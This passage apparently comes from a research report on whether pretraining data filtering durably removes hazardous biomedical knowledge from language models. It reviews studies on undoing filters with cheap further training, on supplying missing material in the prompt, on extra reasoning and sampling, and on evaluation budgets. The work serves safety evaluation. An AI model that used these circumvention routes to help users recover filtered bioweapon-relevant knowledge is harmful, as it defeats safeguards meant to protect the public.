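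The figure of 30 is more secure than the figure of 7,000 because it falls well within the range of model sizes tested. Rathi and Radford trained each model on the amount of text that makes best use of its training compute, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. One-thirtieth of the largest model's compute would therefore train a model of about 330 million parameters, and one seven-thousandth would train a model of about 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the researchers seem to have extrapolated beyond their data to get the figure of 7,000.

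The slowdown also depends on how well the developer filters. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels had a similar effect. Even a small rise in the error rate noticeably weakened the filter, and each further rise had less effect.

### Why 7,000-fold is not 7,000 times more attempts

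The filtered model predicts medical text as badly as a tiny unfiltered model given one seven-thousandth of the training. The tiny model is just as bad at grammar, arithmetic and following an argument, whereas the filtered model keeps nearly all the general ability of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart on science and humanities questions outside biomedicine and did only slightly worse on biology.

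A filtered model can use that ability to work out an answer, rule out some options or make sense of a document the user supplies. The tiny model can do very little of this. So although the two models have equal medical losses, they could need very different numbers of attempts to answer a medical question.

The cost ratio instead compares the filtered model with its twin, and their losses give a rough estimate of it for short answers. In the example above, the twin's loss is 2.56 and the filtered model's is 4.00, a gap of 1.44 per token. The filtered model therefore gives each correct token a probability about 4.2 times lower, since e^1.44 is about 4.2.

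At a compute slowdown of 100, the filtered model needs about 4.2 times as many attempts when the answer is a single token. If the answer is five tokens long and only one wording is correct, the per-token factors multiply, so at the same slowdown the model needs 4.2^5, or about 1,300, times as many.

Even this calculation unrealistically assumes that the gap is the same for every token. The average covers every token in the medical articles, including jargon and stock phrases. A filtered model could have a high loss because it wasn't trained on the style of medical journals, and still correctly state that aspirin thins the blood. It could also have a modest average loss but lack the one fact a user needs, in which case no number of attempts may be enough. The true ratio of attempts could therefore be far below or far above 7,000, depending on the question.

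### How much further training restores the knowledge

Several studies measure how much further training restores the missing knowledge, which is at least a real cost to the user.

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues trained models on 305 million tokens from two passes through 24,453 scientific papers, in about 10,000 steps, or parameter updates. This was about 1/1,800 of the number of tokens used in pretraining. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted the attack throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models. The same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text.

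O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot. They argue that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra expense, so they expect the text to be the bottleneck.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs $50. They conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. They treat 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues describe it as an amount that their models resisted. If that description is right, full recovery would take more than 305 million tokens, so the observation is censored, like that of a run that hits its token budget.

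Either way, collecting the text costs far more than the computing. If it costs $20,000, in line with O'Brien and colleagues' guess of tens of thousands, that is 400 times the cost of the run. Counting only processor hours would therefore leave out nearly all of the attacker's expense.

Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical articles until the loss matched the unfiltered model's. They did the same with a model that had gone through unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, and the model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens needed 13 times as many. The same two kinds of filter had slowdowns of 30 and 7,000. Placeholders were the stronger filter by both measures, but the gap between the filters was about 9-fold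 in tokens and about 230-fold in slowdown.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative that keeps hazardous text in the training data but reserves a small set of parameters to try to confine what the model learns from it. When the model trained on text labelled as hazardous, only the reserved parameters changed. When it trained on text labelled as safe, the researchers switched those parameters off so that the model would learn to work without them. Text without a confident label trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

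The method is meant to handle hazardous text that the classifier misses. Such text would train the whole model under ordinary filtering. With this method, once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those parameters, and the developer deletes that knowledge along with the other hazardous knowledge stored there.

Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

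They then removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, and compared their method with two filters. The weak filter dropped articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Further training then brought each model's biology loss back to the level of an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the loss |
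|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Removable parameters | 92 million |

The original text contained about 137 million biology tokens, so undoing the strict filter took about two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model had seen. That is much more than the 13 million, but these models are tiny, and Shilov and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept. They measured only loss, because models of this size are too weak for tests such as WMDP. The method also slowed learning of general subjects by about 5% to 6%.

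Removable parameters make it cheaper to measure the extra inference, time and retries a model needs when it lacks hazardous knowledge. One training run produces a model with the knowledge and a model without it, so an evaluator gets a matched pair for little more than the price of one. The pair isn't quite the same as a filtered model and its unfiltered twin, because the model without the knowledge was trained on the hazardous text and then had parameters deleted. Unlearning researchers face a similar issue when they compare an altered model with one retrained from scratch.

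Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the filtered models' training data. As in Rathi and Radford's study, filtering mattered more as models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale, compared with 0.071 for a filtered model. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. They also report that Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

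Further training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The range is wide because the researchers tested the model only at intervals, and it recovered between two tests. Like their estimate for O'Brien and colleagues' models, this cost excludes the work of obtaining and preparing the data.

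Recovery took more compute in larger models, but each training token also takes more compute in a larger model. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the compute needed for recovery rose by a factor of between 3 and 6, while the compute per token rose by a factor of about 4.6. The largest model may therefore have needed no more data than the next largest, so the rise in compute is not clear evidence that filtering works better in larger models.

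A cost of $80 spread over 1,000 questions adds eight cents to each. Casper and colleagues point out that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think the most a developer can hope for is to make this process burdensome enough, and on these figures the cost of computing alone is too low to do that.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a user supplies the missing text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers that stood in for hazardous material. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models being tested received only the question in the closed-book test, and the question with its abstract in the open-book test.

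The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the matching unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract they were given, even when it contained the answer. But none of the defences, alone or combined, worked when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the abstract.

The test is easy for the filtered model because somebody has already found the right paper, and the answer is in a paragraph that a layperson could follow. Combining five papers that each assume years of background would be much harder, and a filtered model might need far more attempts at that than an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues did not test such tasks, so their result covers only the easiest case.

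They also see a use for this weakness. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers could give only trusted scientists access to a database of the missing material. Those scientists would then need less inference, less time and fewer retries than other users to reach hazardous results with the same filtered model.

### What developers disclose, and the missing inference curve

Developers have released little about how well their own filters work. OpenAI wrote in its model card for gpt-oss that it had reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues checked the public statements of several leading developers in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result. The compute needed for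 filtering does not explain why developers have released so little, since O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive filter added less than 1% to the compute for training.

Anthropic seems to have become less interested in filtering. One of its safeguards staff has written that narrow filters had relatively small effects on its models' abilities in chemistry and biology. Broader filters gave mixed results, and making them work would probably have meant removing so much science that the models became much less useful. The employee also expected filtering to become even less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. These are a developer's reasons for a decision, given without scores, numbers of attempts or token counts that outsiders could check. They are consistent with the open-book result and with the small effect that Chen and colleagues measured.

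A brief search found no study from 2026 that plots success against the amount of inference for a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. This may be partly because the model pairs from O'Brien and colleagues and from Rathi and Radford were trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so they could not be expected to reason for 50,000. Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the lost ability prompting or further training could recover, and left that to future work. Rathi and Radford did not measure how much longer a filtered model would have to reason.

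Training new pairs of filtered and unfiltered models would be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and a model that reasons well needs far more training than theirs had. But they have released their filtered models and the unfiltered counterpart, so researchers could already study repeated attempts by plotting pass@k for these models on harmless questions.

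Until somebody does, the published costs are nearly all in units of training:

| Study | Unit of cost | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, further training | Steps and tokens of training that the filter withstands (10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens) | Further training |
| O'Brien and colleagues, open-book test | None; accuracy with the abstract in the prompt | Inference, but with no measure of effort |
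| Rathi and Radford, compute slowdown | Training compute at equal medical loss (about 30-fold for documents, over 7,000-fold for tokens) | Pretraining |
| Rathi and Radford, recovery | Tokens needed to match the twin's loss (1.5 to 13 times as many as after unlearning) | Further training |
| Chen and colleagues | None; accuracy on one attempt | None |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology tokens needed to restore the unfiltered loss (85 to 92 million) | Further training |
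| Maiwald and colleagues | Compute and dollars needed to restore performance (up to about $80) | Further training |

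## Can longer reasoning or more samples supply what filtering removed?

Without measurements of how success changes with extra inference in a filtered model and its unfiltered twin, the best evidence comes from ordinary models and from small models that never saw a particular set of facts. Extra inference can help a model recall a fact it encodes but rarely produces, infer a fact from others it encodes, or make more guesses. Filtering should affect these differently, so a rise in success is hard to interpret until the evaluator knows which of them is causing it.

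### Recalling an encoded fact

Written reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions, even when there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Each model had the same parameters in both modes, so it encoded the same facts. The researchers asked 1,000 questions from each of two collections, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, without search access, and estimated pass@k for up to 100 attempts.

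Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both collections, and the gain was often larger at high k than at one attempt. In some cases pass@k nearly doubled, such as for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. With reasoning, the models reached answers that they rarely reached in 100 attempts without it. If reasoning only made likely answers likelier, pass@k with and without reasoning should converge as attempts increase. Multi-step deduction doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain, because about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and the more complex ones showed no clearly larger gain, though there were few of them.

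Part of the gain comes from extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model got 26.2% of single attempts right with this filler, compared with 20.6% when it answered directly. On EntityQuestions, it got 55.4% right with the filler and 45.7% without it. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit grew only up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

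Filler never matched real reasoning, because the model also benefits from facts it writes down while reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the answer right when it first listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts like these from the reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in pass@k from reasoning.

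A filter could weaken this effect by removing the related facts too. Suppose a developer deletes everything about Nepal's monarchy except one mention of the tenth king. The model may encode that mention but have no list of kings to help it recall the name, and it may list the wrong kings instead. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact the researchers could check in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Question difficulty explains some of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

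How much reasoning can recover depends on whether the model encodes the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They showed each model the passage leading up to a fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question, without reasoning. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right. They counted it as known if the model passed the same threshold, without the passage, on each of four questions. Two of these asked about the fact in the order the text gave it, and two asked in reverse.

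The results divide the facts into five groups:

| Model | Encoded, known without reasoning | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Encoded, not known | Not encoded, known with reasoning | Not encoded, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 0.5% | 23.1% |

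Frontier models such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But 26% to 34% of the facts were ones they encoded but could not reliably produce without reasoning, and 11% to 12% were ones they encoded but could not reliably produce even with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the model could not reliably produce without it, but only about 5% to 20% of the facts that the model did not encode.

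Longer reasoning should therefore help much less with facts that a filter has truly removed, though this is an inference, since Calderon and colleagues tested no matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models. Suppose a filtered model and its unfiltered twin both fail on 100 questions when they answer immediately. The twin encodes 80 of the answers and the filtered model encodes 10. If reasoning recovers half of the encoded answers and a tenth of the others, the twin gets 42 questions right and the filtered model gets 14. Extra reasoning can therefore make a filter look more effective, because it reveals a difference between two models that both scored zero without it.

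### When the filter leaves traces

The prediction changes if the filter misses some of the text. A fact that once appeared in 1,000 documents may remain in 20, and models often fail to recall rare facts they have encoded. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Longer reasoning may therefore help a model trained with a leaky filter more than its unfiltered twin, which would lower the cost ratio.

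A filter that looks for explicit statements of a fact can miss a lot of the evidence for it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a model can carry facts from English into Persian. After the researchers removed only the Persian sentences containing both a fact's subject and its object, the model still got many of the facts right in Persian. It even got some right that it failed on in English, so it probably hadn't carried those over from English. Removing text based on the subject alone worked better. This took out 8.50% of the Persian tokens, so in another run the researchers removed 7.79% at random and checked that the drop in accuracy did not come simply from having less text.

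Many failed attempts don't prove that a fact is gone, either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, all 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates and scored them all with a simple classifier, trained on other questions, that used the model's internal activations. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. For 7.2%, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

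In those cases the parameters seem to hold information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but sampling almost never produces the right answer. A user who only draws more samples could therefore draw a great many without getting it. The models in the 2025 experiment did not reason before answering, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that reasoning helps models recall this kind of knowledge. To find out whether a filter removed a fact or only made it harder to recall, an evaluator should give the filtered model the passage that leads up to the fact, as Calderon and colleagues did. They estimate that profiling one frontier model on their whole benchmark costs about $500.

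Recall can improve with few extra tokens. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a set of trivia questions, rewarding correct answers. On new questions from the same set, its recall score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while its average reasoning length grew from 94 tokens to 107. It also improved on other question sets, but on the much harder SimpleQA its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. Telling the model to "think step by step" before this training added 1.1 points on the trivia questions.

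Training of this kind might make it easier for a filtered model to recall the facts it still holds, even if the training questions are unrelated to the filtered subject. Further training on encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing biology knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but that training did not reward recall.

### Inferring a fact from others

Calderon and colleagues use the term "inference without encoding" for facts that a model does not encode but knows when it can reason. For these facts, the model could not complete the original passage but reliably answered all four questions with reasoning. They illustrate how this might happen with a question about where the band Oasis played its first show. A model that doesn't encode the answer might recall that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there and that new bands often played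 at it.

This reasoning makes the Boardwalk plausible, but it doesn't establish that Oasis played there first. So Calderon and colleagues say that the category may include educated guesses, as well as encoded facts that their tests missed. The category covered only 0.1% to 3.2% of facts, depending on the model and on how they handled ambiguous answers. The share is low partly because they chose facts that would be hard to guess and that need no chain of reasoning, and partly because the best models left few facts unencoded. GPT-5-mini failed to encode about 17% of the facts, and reasoning recovered nearly a fifth of those. Scientific results that follow from other results could be much easier to infer than these facts.

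A model may also have made the inference before anyone asks it a question. Treutlein and colleagues studied whether a model could piece together censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training text (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements that gave the distance or direction between a known city and a hidden one, which was identified only by a label such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one. Afterwards, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, name its country and describe its food, without using a chain of thought or seeing the distances again.

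In other tests, models learned the bias of a coin from individual flips, or a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, and allowed no chain of thought, it essentially failed the city and coin tasks. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier training to draw inferences about examples of behavior.

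So deleting every explicit statement of a fact from the training data may not remove the fact from the model. If the model has already inferred it during training, recalling it may take no more tokens than it takes the twin. But the Paris experiment made inference easier than it would be after filtering. It supplied about 5,000 measurements for each hidden city and nothing else, whereas the hints a filter leaves behind would be fewer and mixed in with billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues also found that models make such inferences unreliably, especially smaller models learning complex patterns. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the results probably understate what current models can infer.

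What a model can infer depends heavily on whether the missing knowledge follows from the knowledge that remains. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models on chess games in which no check ever occurred. A player is in check when their king is under attack, and must deal with the attack at once. At the first check of a new game, the models ranked the human player's actual move highest among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for models with the full training.

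Knowing which replies are legal is different from choosing well among them. The smallest of these models gave legal moves an average total probability of 0.57 when a knight gave check, and 0.39 when the only legal reply was to block the attack. A user who could check moves against the rules would therefore need about two or three samples to get a legal one. Further training on replies to knight checks, which no piece can block, raised the first figure to 0.90 but lowered the second to 0.35. So the model did not work out the whole rule from examples of part of it.

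Marosi and Antal found a very different result with SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as lines of text and uses matching digits to show where a ring of atoms closes. They left the closing digits in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The model then gave the correct digit an average probability of 0.0004. If every case had that probability, a user would need about 2,500 draws to see the correct digit once. Two training steps that included the digits raised the probability to 0.36, or about three draws. The digit is a convention, and the model's general progress barely helped it predict the digit.

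The researchers also made an arbitrary version of the chess rule by scrambling the labels of the correct moves. A new model learned the real and scrambled rules at nearly the same speed. A model that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. These models don't write out reasoning, so the experiment cannot show how much a long chain of thought would help. The results suggest that general ability helps much more with rules that fit the rest of a subject than with arbitrary ones.

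Many real subjects mix the two. A model trained without text on a certain blood-pressure drug might infer from general physiology that too much of it would cause dizziness. It could not infer the drug's brand name or the exact dose a regulator approved. The filtered model could therefore need about as much inference, time and retries as an unfiltered one to answer the first question, while no amount would be enough for the other two, even if all three answers came from the same deleted leaflet.

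The filter's breadth also matters, because it affects whether the model still has the facts it needs to reason from. Suppose an answer follows from three facts and the model must be able to recall all of them. If a narrow filter leaves each fact available with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all three are available 73% of the time. If a broad filter cuts that probability to 0.3, the figure falls below 3%. More reasoning can help the model find facts it encodes, but it can't replace a missing one unless the model can derive it too.

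### Testing for inference

Evaluators can test inference directly by removing a known result and seeing if the model can find it again. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes erasing a theorem or algorithm, along with everything that leads to it, and then giving the model permitted axioms or basic tools. Evaluators would use a proof checker or hidden software tests to determine whether the model had derived the result. The method is meant to test scientific discovery, but it would suit filtering research well because checking takes little compute and evaluators could extend the token budget until success levelled off.

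Such a test works only if the removal is complete. If the model still encodes half of the old proof, it may be recalling what it seems to derive. Training on historical text has the same problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on text that stops at that year, and a test of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers treat correct answers about events after 1913 as signs that later text leaked into the training data. That is sensible for most events, since nobody could deduce the winner of a 1950s election from text available in 1913.

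A scientific discovery is harder to interpret. Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, learned only from text written before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026*, the larger question behind the project is whether such a model could anticipate later discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity. If it succeeded, the researchers would still have to rule out a later document in the training data, but they could inspect the derivation and run the model many times to see how much reasoning it needed.

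### Guessing

Eight independent blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time, so a model that knows nothing can still have a high pass@8 on a multiple-choice test. Real models don't always guess independently, though. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model after an unlearning procedure called NPO, and its WMDP-Bio score stayed at 26% however many answers they drew. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. It had lost the ability to answer such questions normally, so a score that doesn't rise with more samples can indicate damage as well as missing knowledge.

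On open-ended questions, a model is more likely to guess correctly when few answers are plausible. *Leak@k* includes a question from a news story about which bus route would replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. A model trained without the story gave an irrelevant answer when it chose the most probable token at each step, but at least one of its 64 random samples gave the correct number, 669. A bus company replacing route 666 may well choose a nearby number, so the model could have guessed 669 without knowing the story, whereas it would be far less likely to guess a telephone number.

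Correct guesses are also hard to pick out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question and found at least one correct answer for about 44% of the questions. Choosing the best candidate with their classifier gave an accuracy of only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for a single answer made from the most probable tokens. They note that some of the correct answers the classifier missed may have been guesses.

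A model that recalls an encoded fact tends to repeat it across attempts, while a model that guesses is right only occasionally. Calderon and colleagues used this difference to test whether reasoning merely makes answers more varied. For models trained to reason, reasoning raised both the share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts and the share with nearly all eight correct. More varied answers can't explain the second increase.

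Google's Gemma3 models, which had no such training, got at least one right answer on more questions when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step, but they were consistently right on fewer. That looks more like wider guessing than better recall. An evaluator testing a filtered model that has no reasoning training could easily see the same pattern, so the number of correct answers to each question is more informative than pass@k alone.

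### Cost ratios for facts that a model never saw

Reisizadeh and colleagues' results include a comparison that isolates guessing better than most. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. One version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, was trained on all 200 authors, and another was trained without 20 of them. The researchers drew 200 answers from each version to every question about those 20 authors, and a separate model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

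Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the best of k answers. Here each answer scores either 0 or 1, so leak@k equals average pass@k, and they estimate it the same way.

| Attempts | Exposed model | Model that never saw the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.407 | 0.236 |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.308 |
| 8 | 0.635 | 0.380 |
| 16 | 0.723 | 0.447 |
| 32 | 0.791 | 0.508 |
| 64 | 0.844 | 0.565 |
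| 128 | 0.886 | 0.622 |

The unexposed model reached 62.2% after 128 attempts, even though it had never seen the invented facts. Some answers were probably easy to guess. One question asks what field an author's books focus on, which has a limited number of plausible answers. Other answers may follow partly from the question, since an author's birthplace suggests a nationality and a likely kind of name.

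For each success rate that the unexposed model reached, we can use these scores to estimate how many attempts the exposed model needed to reach the same rate. *Leak@k* does not report this comparison. For example, the unexposed model reached 0.622 after 128 attempts. The exposed model reached 0.527 after four attempts and 0.635 after eight, so 0.622 is 88% of the way between them. If success rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, the exposed model needed 4 × 2^0.88, or about 7.4 attempts. The unexposed model therefore needed about 17 times as many attempts (128 ÷ 7.4).

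| Success rate | Attempts, unexposed model | Attempts, exposed model | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.308 | 4 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.380 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.447 | 16 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.508 | 32 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.565 | 64 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| 0.622 | 128 | 7.4 | 17.4 |

No single ratio of attempts describes this pair of models, because the ratio rises with the success rate. It is about 4 at 31%, 6 at 45% and 17 at 62%. These figures allow fractional attempts, such as 1.1. Rounding up to whole attempts would change the first ratio to 2 and the last to 16, but the ratio would still rise. The difference between the models' success rates would not show this increase, because it stays between 26 and 28 percentage points from 16 attempts to 128, while the ratio of attempts nearly triples.

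The ratio probably rises because the unexposed model gets the guessable questions early, and the remaining answers are names and titles it is unlikely to produce. Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted a power law to each model's failure rate. Extending their fits to a 90% success rate gives about 240 attempts for the exposed model and 860,000 for the unexposed model, a ratio of about 3,600. Because 860,000 is nearly 7,000 times the largest number of attempts they measured, this is only a rough indication that the ratio would keep growing.

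Grading errors could change these figures considerably. If the grader accepted 0.5% of wrong answers at random, a model with no knowledge would appear to succeed on 47% of questions after 128 attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues got similar patterns with a different automatic grader, but two graders can make the same mistakes. If many of the unexposed model's late successes are false, the true ratio is higher.

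The benefit of extra attempts also depends on the sampling settings. The table's results come from sampling at temperature 1 with no limit on which tokens the model could pick. When the researchers allowed only the most probable tokens, extra attempts made little difference.

An evaluator also shouldn't expect a model that lacks the facts to score near zero. The researchers' own method for erasing knowledge produced a model that reached only 4.1% after 128 attempts, far below the model that had never seen the authors. The model trained to forget them can't know less about them than the one that never saw them. The method trains the model away from any sampled answer that matches the truth, so it suppresses lucky guesses as well as memories. A very low pass@k may therefore be a sign of suppression, which further training might reverse more easily than it could teach a missing fact.

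The ratios of 4 to 17 would not apply to a large filtered model. Llama-3.2-1B is tiny by current standards, it answered without extended reasoning, and it learned the facts from a small fine-tuning set rather than in pretraining. Those facts are about fictional authors, so a stronger model would have little more to reason from. But filtering a real science leaves related knowledge in the model, which could lower the ratio for results that follow from that knowledge. The ratio could be far higher for long, arbitrary details with millions of possible values.

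## Do evaluators try hard enough, and does it make filtering look better than it is?

Most published scores for filtered models come from a single, immediate answer. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to hold a conversation or act as agents, because they planned to ask only single questions. They tried very hard to attack their models with further training, using up to 10,000 steps, but hardly tried other methods.

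Ordinary models score higher when evaluators use more resources to test them, in some subjects much higher. Judging a filter requires comparing how much the filtered model and its unfiltered twin each gain from those extra resources.

### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much evaluations miss at the usual budgets, using 12 models and seven benchmarks. Six of the models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, took the five main benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath, HealthBench, TerminalBench (jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a computer) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). Each of these models attempted each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. For the other two benchmarks, which covered cybersecurity, the researchers reused results that AISI had already collected.

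On the main benchmarks, a run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, which for HealthBench was about 600 times the usual amount. Models can't read that much text at once, so whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary of it. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a separate model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

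| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain beyond the usual budget | Gain from answering again, no feedback | Gain from answering again, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
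| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains overlap because a model uses tokens when it answers again, so they can't be added together. The gains of about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are averages with a spread of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

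The shortfall also depends on the starting budget. The table shows almost no gain on the two software benchmarks because some published tests already allow 7 million to 16 million tokens. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

The larger budget made almost no difference on HealthBench, the benchmark closest to the subjects that developers filter. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that medical questions may depend on what a model knows rather than on how long it works, but they also suspect problems with their grading and agent software. The grader was a small model, and the differences between its marks and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of about 0.24 on average, where full marks are 1. Keeping the best of several such noisy marks raises a score even if the answers don't improve,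 so HealthBench's gains from answering again may partly reflect this noise. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

Cybersecurity gives the clearest evidence that evaluators stop too early. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the testing company Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

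Ordinary users can afford budgets like these. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Someone with a single task can easily pay that, but an evaluator has to pay it several times per task for each model. This gives evaluators a reason to stop early that the users they worry about don't have.

Readers often can't tell whether an evaluator stopped early. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published accounts of tests on these benchmarks, and 42 did not state a token limit.

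### What feedback adds

In the runs without feedback, the software replied to every answer with "Your answer has been saved". In the runs with feedback, it told the model whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned) and stopped the run at the first fully correct answer.

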